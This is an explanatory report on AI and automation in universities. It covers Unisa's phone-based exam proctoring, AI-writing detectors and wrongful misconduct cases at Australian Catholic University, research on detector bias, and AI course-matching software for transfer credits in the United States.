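The Covid lockdown of 2020 kept Unisa from holding exams in its halls, so it hurriedly built an online system for that year's May and June exams. Hypertext, a South African technology site, reports that the system had many problems and that Unisa repeatedly failed to release results, but still decided to hold all future exams online. It then dropped more than 1,600 contract workers who had supervised the halls. In The Citizen's *Over 1600 Unisa exam invigilators dismissed*, Unisa spokesperson Tommy Huma said online assessment would avoid interruptions if the pandemic returned and suited the university's strategic goals.

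Huma did not mention cost, but the change still works as an efficiency measure because Unisa no longer pays people to watch exams in person. The supplier, The Invigilator, also markets remote proctoring to universities as affordable and scalable in *How Does Remote Assessment Monitoring/Proctoring Work*. How much Unisa saves is unclear, because it has to pay for the software and its lecturers now check what the software flags.

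Unisa first tried two supervision tools, the Invigilator app and IRIS, at the end of 2020, after it closed its exam halls. By 2024, students were complaining about the app, and the pandemic no longer explained the remote exams. Ramogoai Magano, an acting vice principal, answered with "an emphatic no" when asked whether Unisa would go back to exam halls, according to Sefularo (2024), in *Unisa ‘working’ to address 1,400 pending disciplinary cases*.

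### What the app records and what students need

The app imitates an invigilator walking round the hall by prompting students at random moments to take a selfie, photograph an identity document and, if the exam is handwritten, photograph the answer script. It also records sound. The Invigilator (2026), the company behind the app, lists these functions in its guide for Unisa students and tells them to allow access to the phone's camera, microphone and location. The app also logs each time a student leaves or minimises it.

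AI does only part of this. *The Invigilator App and Some VUCA Elements It Triggers in Students*, by Chaka and Shange, explains that facial recognition compares each selfie with a "master" photo that the student took when registering, and that another check looks for people holding up a photograph. According to Unisa, software also analyses the recordings for talking. Location tracking is simpler. Wits Vuvuzela's *Unisa digs in heels over online invigilation app* (2021) reports that the system was set to flag students who wrote in the same place. That could catch students cheating together, but it could also flag sisters working at the same table at home. The supplier says that examiners review the flagged data, so a person should make the final decision.

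Students supervised by phone have to provide the desk, light and quiet that an exam hall used to supply, along with a smartphone, enough charge and a connection. The Invigilator says its app works on any smartphone and uses little battery or data, but warns that students may not find it in the app store if their phone's software is out of date. A student can read the questions and run the app on one phone, though the company recommends two devices.

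Some of the design suits people with poor connections. Students have 48 hours after an exam to upload the photos and recordings, so a network failure that evening need not matter. But they have only ten minutes to photograph every page of a handwritten script for the app, and they must send the script to Unisa separately. In modules that use Turnitin, a program that checks texts for copying, Unisa gives 0 per cent to any answer that is not typed, so a student who owns only a phone has to type the whole exam on it.

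### Withheld marks and disciplinary cases

In 2021 Unisa used the two tools for shorter timed exams at the end of a degree. Thirteen per cent of the students who should have used the app did not, according to Unisa's *Feedback to students regarding the 2021 online examinations*. The university treated the various failures differently.

| What went wrong in 2021 | What Unisa did |
|---|---|
| Students started too late, or the supplier lacked their details (fewer than 2,500 students) | Released the marks |
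| The server failed, or the code that starts the app was missing, for a whole module | Cancelled the supervision and released the marks |
| A student had permission not to use the app, but Unisa had no record of it | Withheld the marks until the student appealed with proof |
| A student did not use the app | Withheld the marks, sent a warning and offered another exam |

These remedies were fairly generous to students who could document what had happened. The university used messages on the WhatsApp helpline as evidence, so students who panicked and did not write to it had none.

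Unisa's *Post-examination communique regarding the October/November 2026 examinations* (2026) sets out stricter rules for the exams that have just ended. Unisa withholds the marks of anyone who spent more than ten minutes in total outside the app, used no supervision tool or had a camera that failed. After a first attempt, most of these students can sit the next exam. After a second, they must register for the module again, which normally means paying again. Postgraduates who would have failed anyway must re-register even after a first attempt.

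Students also had to switch off mobile data once the app was running. Unisa acknowledges that if they left it on, other programs in the background may have caused the app to record them as absent. This rule is easy to follow in a house with Wi-Fi, but a student whose only connection is mobile data has to switch it on again to submit the script or ask the helpline for advice.

Unisa has made it harder for students to get help after a power cut. In 2021 it told students to apply for a special exam if a power cut or network failure had disrupted theirs. Now only postgraduates can apply, at their first attempt and within ten days. Undergraduates have to use their second and last attempt.

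Students can appeal against withheld marks until 31 January 2027. They cannot buy a copy of a flagged script or have it marked again. The notice doesn't give the number of students flagged or of appeals, and neither it nor the 2021 notice separates students by province, income or type of phone. So nobody outside the university can tell whether rural or poorer students lose more marks because of the app than other students do.

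Unisa handles suspected cheating separately. In April 2024 it had about 1,456 cases waiting, mostly for plagiarism and breaches of the Turnitin rules, and planned to settle 75 a week, a pace that would clear them in nearly five months. Sefularo reports that the university had already closed the cases over breaches of the app's rules with warning letters, because the offences were minor. Penalties for cheating run from a mark of 0 per cent to expulsion, and a suspension also applies at other South African universities.

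Unisa says that 98 per cent of students who face disciplinary proceedings are convicted. The rate could be high because staff refer only students against whom they have strong evidence, or because students struggle to defend themselves. The figure doesn't cover students who lose their marks for leaving the app, since they normally appeal through an online form instead of facing a hearing.

### What students and lecturers report

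Many students like the app. Makgakga (2025), in *Take-home Examination Proctoring Technologies*, questioned 24 Unisa students training to teach mathematics. Twenty-one found remote proctoring useful and 18 found it easy to use. Several said cheating had been easier in exam halls, where invigilators missed it. This matters to honest students, whose degrees lose value if others cheat.

Half of the 24 also had complaints, largely about housing and equipment. One student lived with others in a house of one or two rooms. Other students described power cuts and slow networks. The app rejected dark or blurred photos but did not allow a flash, so students lost exam time retaking them. Makgakga thinks many may have had older phones because they came from poorer homes.

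The sample is small and probably too favourable. The 24 participants volunteered from among the module's 367 students and replied by email to a researcher at their own university. People who had given up on the course could not take part. The study shows what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are.

Chaka and Shange, who both teach English at Unisa, interviewed seven lecturers about the 2023 exams. One said that a huge number of recordings were flagged and took a long time to work through. Many contained conversations in languages the lecturers did not understand, so they listened for English words connected with the exam. That lecturer considered the information from the recordings unreliable. Background talk is more likely in a crowded home, so the sound check probably flags poorer students more often.

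Lecturers also answered requests for help. Students reported that the helpline sent them back to their lecturers, who could not see the students' screens. The cost of the app does not include this work. If an exam with 1,000 candidates produces two flagged one-minute clips per candidate, listening to them all once takes about 33 hours.

Unisa usually responds to complaints by telling students to practise with mock exams, though it admitted in 2024 that few do. *CSET and CAS students, help us test the new proctoring solution* (2026) acknowledges recurring technical problems with Unisa's supervision tools. Unisa is testing its own replacement, which runs on a personal laptop, and warns that work laptops often block it. If the new program replaces the phone app, a student who has only a phone, or only an employer's laptop, will be worse off.

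Massey University, New Zealand's main public provider of distance degrees, stopped using automated exam monitoring after a major technical failure in 2024, according to RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025). Massey has far fewer students than Unisa, so it can more easily find another way to examine them.

### What rural students gain

A student who takes five exams a year and lives two hours from the nearest exam hall saves 20 hours of travel by writing at home, plus the fares and perhaps five days' pay. A parent or shift worker may be unable to sit the exam without these savings. Unisa reported in 2021 that participation was consistently higher in online exams than in exam halls.

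A rise in the number of students sitting exams does not necessarily mean that more of them get a mark. Unisa did not publish the size of the rise, so the attendance figures here are invented. If 80 of every 100 students sit an exam in a hall, and 90 sit it online, more students take the online exam. But if the university then withholds 13 per cent of the online marks, as it did among supervised students in 2021, only about 78 get a result. Some of the 13 per cent may have avoided supervision on purpose, and most got another chance. Many of the online exams in 2021 were also unsupervised, which may have attracted students.

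Phone supervision most helps students who live far from an exam hall and have a quiet room and a good signal. It most hurts those in crowded homes with poor connections. Many rural students live far from a hall but also have crowded homes and poor connections. Letting students choose between writing at home and in a supervised room would serve them better than requiring either, but it would bring back some of the cost of the halls. North-West University, another public university in South Africa, told its distance and part-time students to use the same app at designated exam centres (NWU, *The Invigilator*, 2025), so they had to both travel and own a smartphone.

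### Nearly 6,000 cases at Australian Catholic University

Checking essays by software should demand less of students than supervising exams by phone, because they do not need any equipment. The difficulty comes when the software is wrong. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC that Australian Catholic University (ACU) had registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them concerning AI. These figures came from internal documents, and Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called them "substantially overstated". She said that the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, which would be about 1,500 cases on the ABC's total, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

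The ABC's figures and ACU's do not fit together. If 90 per cent of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. Breaches of other kinds made up half of those confirmed, so ACU could have confirmed no more than about 1,200 in total, yet it says it dismissed only a quarter of referrals. Either the ABC's numbers are too high or thousands of cases ended with neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. Some of those may have ended in a finding of poor academic practice, a milder outcome that ACU allows lecturers to record.

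Some students whose cases were dismissed will have used AI. But the students Bergin interviewed had to prove their innocence. ACU staff asked for handwritten and typed notes and for internet search histories, a practice Broadley said had since ended. A paramedic student whose essay the software had marked as 84 per cent AI-written handed over dozens of pages of evidence. When the student asked for the university's evidence, ACU sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

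Delay did as much harm as the accusation. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a 22-year-old nursing student who was applying for her first job. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate post. A student with savings or family support could wait more easily for the next round of jobs. ACU told another student that ten weeks was within the time allowed, citing high case numbers and too few staff. Bergin gives no breakdown by income or age, but ABC News reported that Queensland University of Technology had flagged a mature-aged law student and many of her classmates, who were all citing the same cases and legislation.

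ACU had rules that should have prevented much of this. Its *Turnitin AI detection false positive risks* warned staff about wrong results in May 2023, and its *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* later told them never to rely on the detector alone. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. But emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that staff regularly relied on the report alone.

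ACU did not give saving money as its reason for using the tool, which was added to the plagiarism software it already had. Detectors save markers' time, and a tutor at the University of Melbourne told the student union, UMSU, that the detector there was a cost-saving mechanism. At ACU, investigations seem to have used up the time saved in marking.

ACU turned the detector off on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to its *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). Bergin reports that ACU had found the tool ineffective and had known of problems for more than a year. *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA, lists the concerns as poor reliability, missed AI text, students being unable to see how results were reached, and no way to tell light help from a fully generated essay. Lecturers can still refer students on other evidence, and complaints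 continued. In September 2025, one student wrote that staff had suspected AI in a description of a patient's heart rate.

### How detectors work and whom they misjudge

Language models estimate how likely each word is, given the words before it, and the text they write tends to consist of likely words. Many AI detectors use the same idea and treat very predictable writing as a sign of AI. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that Turnitin's detector looks for English patterns typical of AI, scores sentences and groups of sentences, and flags them only at 98 per cent confidence.

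People also write predictably, especially in a second language. Someone with a vocabulary of 5,000 English words uses common words and safe sentence patterns. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants. On average the detectors misclassified 61 per cent of them as AI-written, but were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the error rate dropped to about 12 per cent. So students could reduce their risk of being wrongly flagged by having ChatGPT revise their essays.

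Later tests of better-built detectors mostly contradict this result. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and found no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin, whose detector was not among the seven Liang tested, reported similar error rates for native and non-native speakers in texts of at least 300 words, though it was testing its own product. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tried wrongly flagged almost no human text.

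The bias Liang found therefore depends on the product. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* makes a similar point, that much of the criticism of detectors concerns poor free tools. But universities do not always use the best product, and results for one product do not carry over to another. The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a University of Maryland study in which one older detector wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of human-written text.

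Turnitin says its detector is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Miami Herald. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays would flag 1,000 out of 100,000. The share of flagged essays that are honest depends on how many AI-written essays the detector also flags. If it flags 20,000 of those, about one flagged essay in 21 is honest, and if it flags only 1,000, half are.

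An average false-flag rate of 1 per cent can also hide a wide gap between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the honest essays come from second-language writers, and the detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of those but only 0.5 per cent of the other 80,000. That makes 600 false flags in the smaller group and 400 in the larger, still 1,000 in all, but a second-language writer is six times as likely to face an investigation. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes the emotional effect of formal investigations on students.

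### What universities use instead

Several universities have followed ACU. The University of Cape Town dropped its detector in 2025 because such tools flag honest students and miss AI text, according to Cape Times' *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (2025). An opinion article, Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025), urged others to do the same. Universities without a detector still have to find out whether students can do the work themselves. The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments and supervises others.

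More supervised assessment means more remote proctoring for students who live far away. At a senate meeting in August 2026, the University of Newcastle, in Australia, approved ending its use of Turnitin's AI detection at the end of the year and continuing to supervise some assessments in online courses over Zoom, according to its *Senate News* (2026). Murdoch University, in Perth, has replaced its external exam centres with remote exams for online students who live more than 100 kilometres from their campus, according to its *Remote eExam to Replace External Exams Centre from Semester 1, 2026* (2026). These students no longer have to travel to an exam centre, but they need a room where nobody will interrupt them.

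## Deciding which credits count: AI in student transfer

Students who change colleges can lose credit for courses they have passed. Some American public universities are trying out software that compares a course taken elsewhere with their own courses and suggests the closest match. They hope to save staff time and make credits easier to transfer. The evidence so far shows that the software finds matches well, but it does not yet show that students keep more credits.

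### How many credits students lose

The best-known estimate of credits lost in transfer is old. *Students Need More Information to Help Reduce Challenges in Transferring College Credits* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 35 per cent of students changed college at least once between 2004 and 2009, and estimated that they lost 43 per cent of their credits on average. According to CC Daily, students who went from a public two-year college to a public four-year one lost 22 per cent, the smallest loss on any route. They made up 26 per cent of those who transferred, so the rest must have lost about half their credits on average.

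More recent figures look similar. *Advancing credit mobility through stakeholder-informed AI design and adoption* (Kwak, Adelkar and Pardos, 2026) puts the national average at 56 to 60 per cent of credits accepted, close enough to GAO's result that it may rest on the same data. The State University of New York (SUNY), a system of 64 institutions, accepts 64 to 67 per cent and aims for 80. The paper does not break down either rate by age or income, so it cannot show whether returning adults do worse. The House Committee on Education and Workforce has asked GAO for more information on credit transfer.

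Even a small loss of credits can be expensive. Kwak and colleagues cite research showing that, in certain states, students who lose more than seven credits in transfer would have paid no more had they started at a four-year university. A student who brings 60 credits from a two-year college and loses 22 per cent of them loses about 13.

### How the software matches courses

Zachary Pardos, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked on course matching since at least 2019. The method that his team tested at SUNY works like this:

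1. A language model turns the title and catalogue description of each course into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Georgia Tech's Jill Watson does with course documents.
2. The software adjusts the numbers for each college's way of describing its courses. It learns the adjustment from pairs of courses that staff have already declared equivalent.
3. It compares a student's course with every course at the new college and ranks them by similarity. When the team searched for new matches, it ignored any with a score below 0.547, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
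4. A professor or a member of staff approves or rejects the suggestion.
5. The college stores the decision, so the next student with the same course need not wait for a new review.

The second step is the team's main contribution. Each college *i* has its own grid of numbers, *M<sub>i</sub>*. Multiplying a course's numbers, *x<sub>i</sub>*, by this grid moves the course into a space that all the colleges share. Multiplying the result by *M<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>*, which is college *j*'s grid with its rows and columns swapped, moves the course into that college's space. Training picks the grids that bring *x<sub>i</sub>M<sub>i</sub>M<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>* as close as possible to *x<sub>j</sub>*, the numbers of the course that staff judged equivalent.

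At SUNY Cortland, for example, the language model barely distinguished between 11 internship courses from different departments, because their descriptions contained little beyond "internship" and a department code. The adjustment moved each course closer to others in its subject.

### Accuracy and what staff think

The team had 120,749 courses from 52 SUNY institutions and 156,968 course pairs that SUNY had already approved. The team hid a fifth of the pairs, trained the software on the rest and checked whether it could find the hidden ones, then repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. The best version ranked the right course first in 76 per cent of cases and in the top five in 93 per cent. The best earlier method reached 14 and 36 per cent.

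This is a large improvement, but every course in the test had a correct match. Colleges also need software that can detect when there is none. To set the cut-off score, the team used random pairs of courses as examples of non-matches, and most of these are easy to tell apart. It is much harder to tell apart two algebra courses that share a vocabulary but cover different material.

Researchers showed suggestions from an older model to 41 transfer staff in New York State and 19 SUNY faculty. For each course, they saw seven suggestions and could accept one or none. Staff accepted one for 63 per cent of courses and faculty for 59 per cent. Several objected that the software matched words instead of content, for example by pairing Topics in Algebra with Elements of Algebra. One professor would not trust the software's stated confidence, or a less experienced colleague who relied on it. A university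 that handed approvals to junior staff to save money would be doing what that professor feared.

Kwak and colleagues then used the better model to search for matches that SUNY had never recorded, and found 2.8 million. If staff accepted 61 per cent of them, as in the survey, SUNY would have about 12 times as many approved pairs as it does now. I would not rely on that projection, because the survey was hypothetical and an acceptance rate for a choice of seven courses may not hold for a single suggestion. But the figure is not absurd, since the better model's first suggestion is right about as often (76 per cent) as the older model's top five included the right course (71 per cent).

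The projection also gives little information about poorer students. Only 12 per cent of the new matches are for transfers from two-year to four-year colleges, the route that most helps students who start at a cheaper college. Nearly half connect one four-year institution with another, and many of the pairs may never be used.

### From SUNY to a network of colleges

CC Daily's *Using AI to streamline college transfers* (2024) describes the launch of the AI Transfer and Articulation Infrastructure Network (ATAIN), whose partners include the American Association of Community Colleges. "Articulation" is the American term for agreeing that two courses are equivalent. By spring 2025, ATAIN had chosen its first group of colleges, according to Community College Journal's *Overcoming transfer obstacles with AI* (2025). These colleges use CourseWise, a product built on the Berkeley research.

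A second, larger pilot involves more than 120 campuses. *Transforming Transfer Pathways Through Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Association of Higher Education Systems (NASH), lists SUNY, Texas A&M, Hawai'i, Minnesota State and Pennsylvania's state system among the participants. Colleges paid nothing in 2025–26. NASH's aims include saving staff time and helping students.

Reviewing transfer credits by hand is slow. Kwak and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing every possible match between California's community colleges and the University of California would require at least 63 million comparisons. At one minute each, they would take more than a million hours. Isaiah Vance of Texas A&M told Government Technology that 37 public universities in Texas may each review the same course (*University-Developed AI Tool Helps Simplify Transfer Process*).

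How much of this time CourseWise saves is unknown. Daniel Knox of NASH told Government Technology that some campuses had cut processes such as admissions decisions and credit evaluations from an average of 45 days to two or three, and that enrolments rose. Knox did not attribute this to the software, and a college can speed up its paperwork without AI. At the time, three of Texas A&M's 12 universities were still preparing to test the tool.

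### A public tool in daily use

The City University of New York (CUNY) has gone further in showing students transfer decisions, though mostly without AI. On *Transfer Explorer*, anyone can look up how a course, training programme or exam transfers and how it counts towards a particular degree. Staff can also use the site to propose new equivalences. The tool covers the last step of the matching process, making decisions for one student available to others.

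Ithaka S+R's parent organisation has built a national version, which draws on decisions colleges have already made. Ithaka S+R's *Scaling Transfer Transparency* (2026) reports on interviews at seven colleges in Connecticut, South Carolina and Washington. Staff liked the tool, but outdated equivalences and unwritten exceptions limited what it could show. Preparing to publish their data led some colleges to correct it. Students and staff were slow to adopt the tool after launch. Ohio is now adopting it for more than 400,000 students, according to *Transfer Explorer Comes to Ohio* (2026).

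None of this work measures whether students end up with more credits, lower bills or a degree. NASH lists features and aims, the SUNY study predicts matches, and the Ithaka report relies on interviews and website traffic. The staggered start of the CourseWise pilot would allow a fair test, with separate results for part-time, older and low-income students.

Researchers would also have to measure how many accepted credits count toward the degree, because a university may accept a course only as an elective that the degree has no room for. The share of credits accepted would then rise, but the student would have just as many courses left to take.

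### What 20 refused credits cost

In this invented example, a 38-year-old care worker left a community college years ago with 60 credits and now wants a bachelor's degree, which takes 120. The university charges $400 a credit plus a $200 fee each term. The student takes six credits a term, two terms a year.

| | All 60 credits count | 20 are refused |
|---|---|---|
| Credits still to earn | 60 | 80 |
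| Terms | 10 | 14 |
| Years | 5 | 7 |
| Tuition | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| Fees | $2,000 | $2,800 |
| Total | $26,000 | $34,800 |

Retaking the 20 refused credits costs the student $8,800, on top of what they paid for them the first time. The $8,800 alone is more than the tuition for Georgia Tech's whole online master's degree. At 45 hours of study per credit, retaking them also takes 900 hours. The student loses four terms, compared with two for a full-time student who takes 15 credits a term.

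Twenty credits are about seven courses. If a professor needs half an hour to check each one, at an assumed $60 an hour, a proper review costs the university $210. If the university skips the review, it saves that money and sells the student another 20 credits. But if the student gives up or goes elsewhere, the university loses the whole $26,000.

Software could change this by making the review cheaper. If it found good matches for four of the seven courses and a professor approved them, the student would save 12 credits, two terms and $5,200.

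### Small colleges and old courses

The software works best for courses with many records. Its adjustment for each college depends on course pairs that staff have already approved, and Kwak and colleagues say this makes the method impractical for institutions without such data. A small rural college that sends three students a year to a particular university may have almost no approved pairs. Even at SUNY, the study left out 12 of the 64 institutions because they did not supply complete data.

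Big systems also cover only some student transfers. Nearly half of SUNY students who transfer leave the system, and the credit decisions stored at SUNY do not bind a university in another state. These students are the main argument for a national network.

The records are often poor. A catalogue may exist only in print, and transcripts may be stored as files that computers read badly. Heather Adams, a consultant who works on transfer, told Government Technology that American higher education data was "a hot mess". Colleges with few technical staff will find it hardest to clean up their records, and their students may then look less qualified than they are.

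Returning adults face a similar problem. If a course ended in 2009, the current catalogue will not describe it, and the student may no longer have the syllabus. The software could still help if the college approved the same course for an earlier student and kept a record of the decision.

### Refusals, reasons and appeals

CourseWise suggests matches and leaves decisions to people, but a busy office could easily start to treat a missing suggestion as a reason to refuse credit. Early versions offered 10 to 12 suggestions, some of them odd (Vance remembers carpentry courses turning up under physics), and the tool now offers one main suggestion. If the SUNY accuracy figure held everywhere, that suggestion would be wrong, on average, for one or two of the care worker's seven courses, and staff who looked no further would refuse credits that should count.

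New federal rules should make this harder. From July 2027, accreditors (the bodies that approve colleges for federal student aid) must ensure that colleges explain in writing every refusal of credit before the student makes a nonrefundable financial commitment, and that they allow an appeal (Blake, 2026, *Colleges Prepare for Credit Transfer Regulations*). The U.S. Department of Education said in its August draft that the explanation must identify the academic basis for the decision, and it made no substantive changes in the final version (Spitalniak, 2026, *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul*). A low similarity score alone would presumably not qualify as an academic reason.

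Colleges still decide whether two courses are comparable. Blake describes the rules as a weaker version of a proposal that would have made acceptance the default. The think tank Third Way called the negotiated text a win for students but noted that it means more work for colleges, and that federal law bars the education secretary from dictating transfer policies. The rules could therefore face a legal challenge.

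The extra work is also a reason to buy software. Blake reports that at least one company selling AI for credit evaluation has seen a surge of interest since the rules emerged. The technology that finds matches can also draft a plausible refusal letter in seconds, and an appeal helps only if someone who knows the subject reads it. *A Transfer-Credit Decision Should Come With an Explanation* (2026), an opinion article in The EDU Ledger, argues that students also need to know how each course counts towards their degree, because the commitment is hard to reverse.

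Accreditors have been fairly welcoming of AI in credit transfer. Kwak and colleagues cite a 2025 statement in which the council of regional accreditors encouraged colleges to use AI to find new equivalences. Kwak and colleagues suggest going further, with a faculty committee checking a sample of the software's matches. This would save far more time than the present practice of approving every match, but it would also let some wrong matches through, and a student who skips a needed course because of one may fail the next course.

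One large accreditor, the Commission on Colleges and Universities, is trying a method that needs no AI. More than 230 of its roughly 800 institutions have signed up to agree on a common list of equivalent general courses, Blake reports. Its members have not yet decided whether they must accept every course on the list. Such an agreement would help students from small colleges as much as those from large ones, as long as both kinds of college join.

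### Credit for what adults learned elsewhere

Many returning students have also learned at work, in the armed forces or through professional exams. Kwak and colleagues think their method could help compare such learning with university courses, but they have not tested it for this use. A training provider may have no course catalogue and few past credit decisions for the software to learn from.

An earlier Canadian project may suit this purpose better. *Automating Transfer Credit Assessment in Student Mobility* (2021), supported by Ontario's council for credit transfer, compared learning outcomes (statements of what a student should be able to do by the end of a course) and combined the results into a score for the whole course. Software could compare bookkeeping certificates in the same way, since they usually come with a list of skills. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience but no certificate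 has no such list to submit, so a person still needs to set a test or look at the work.
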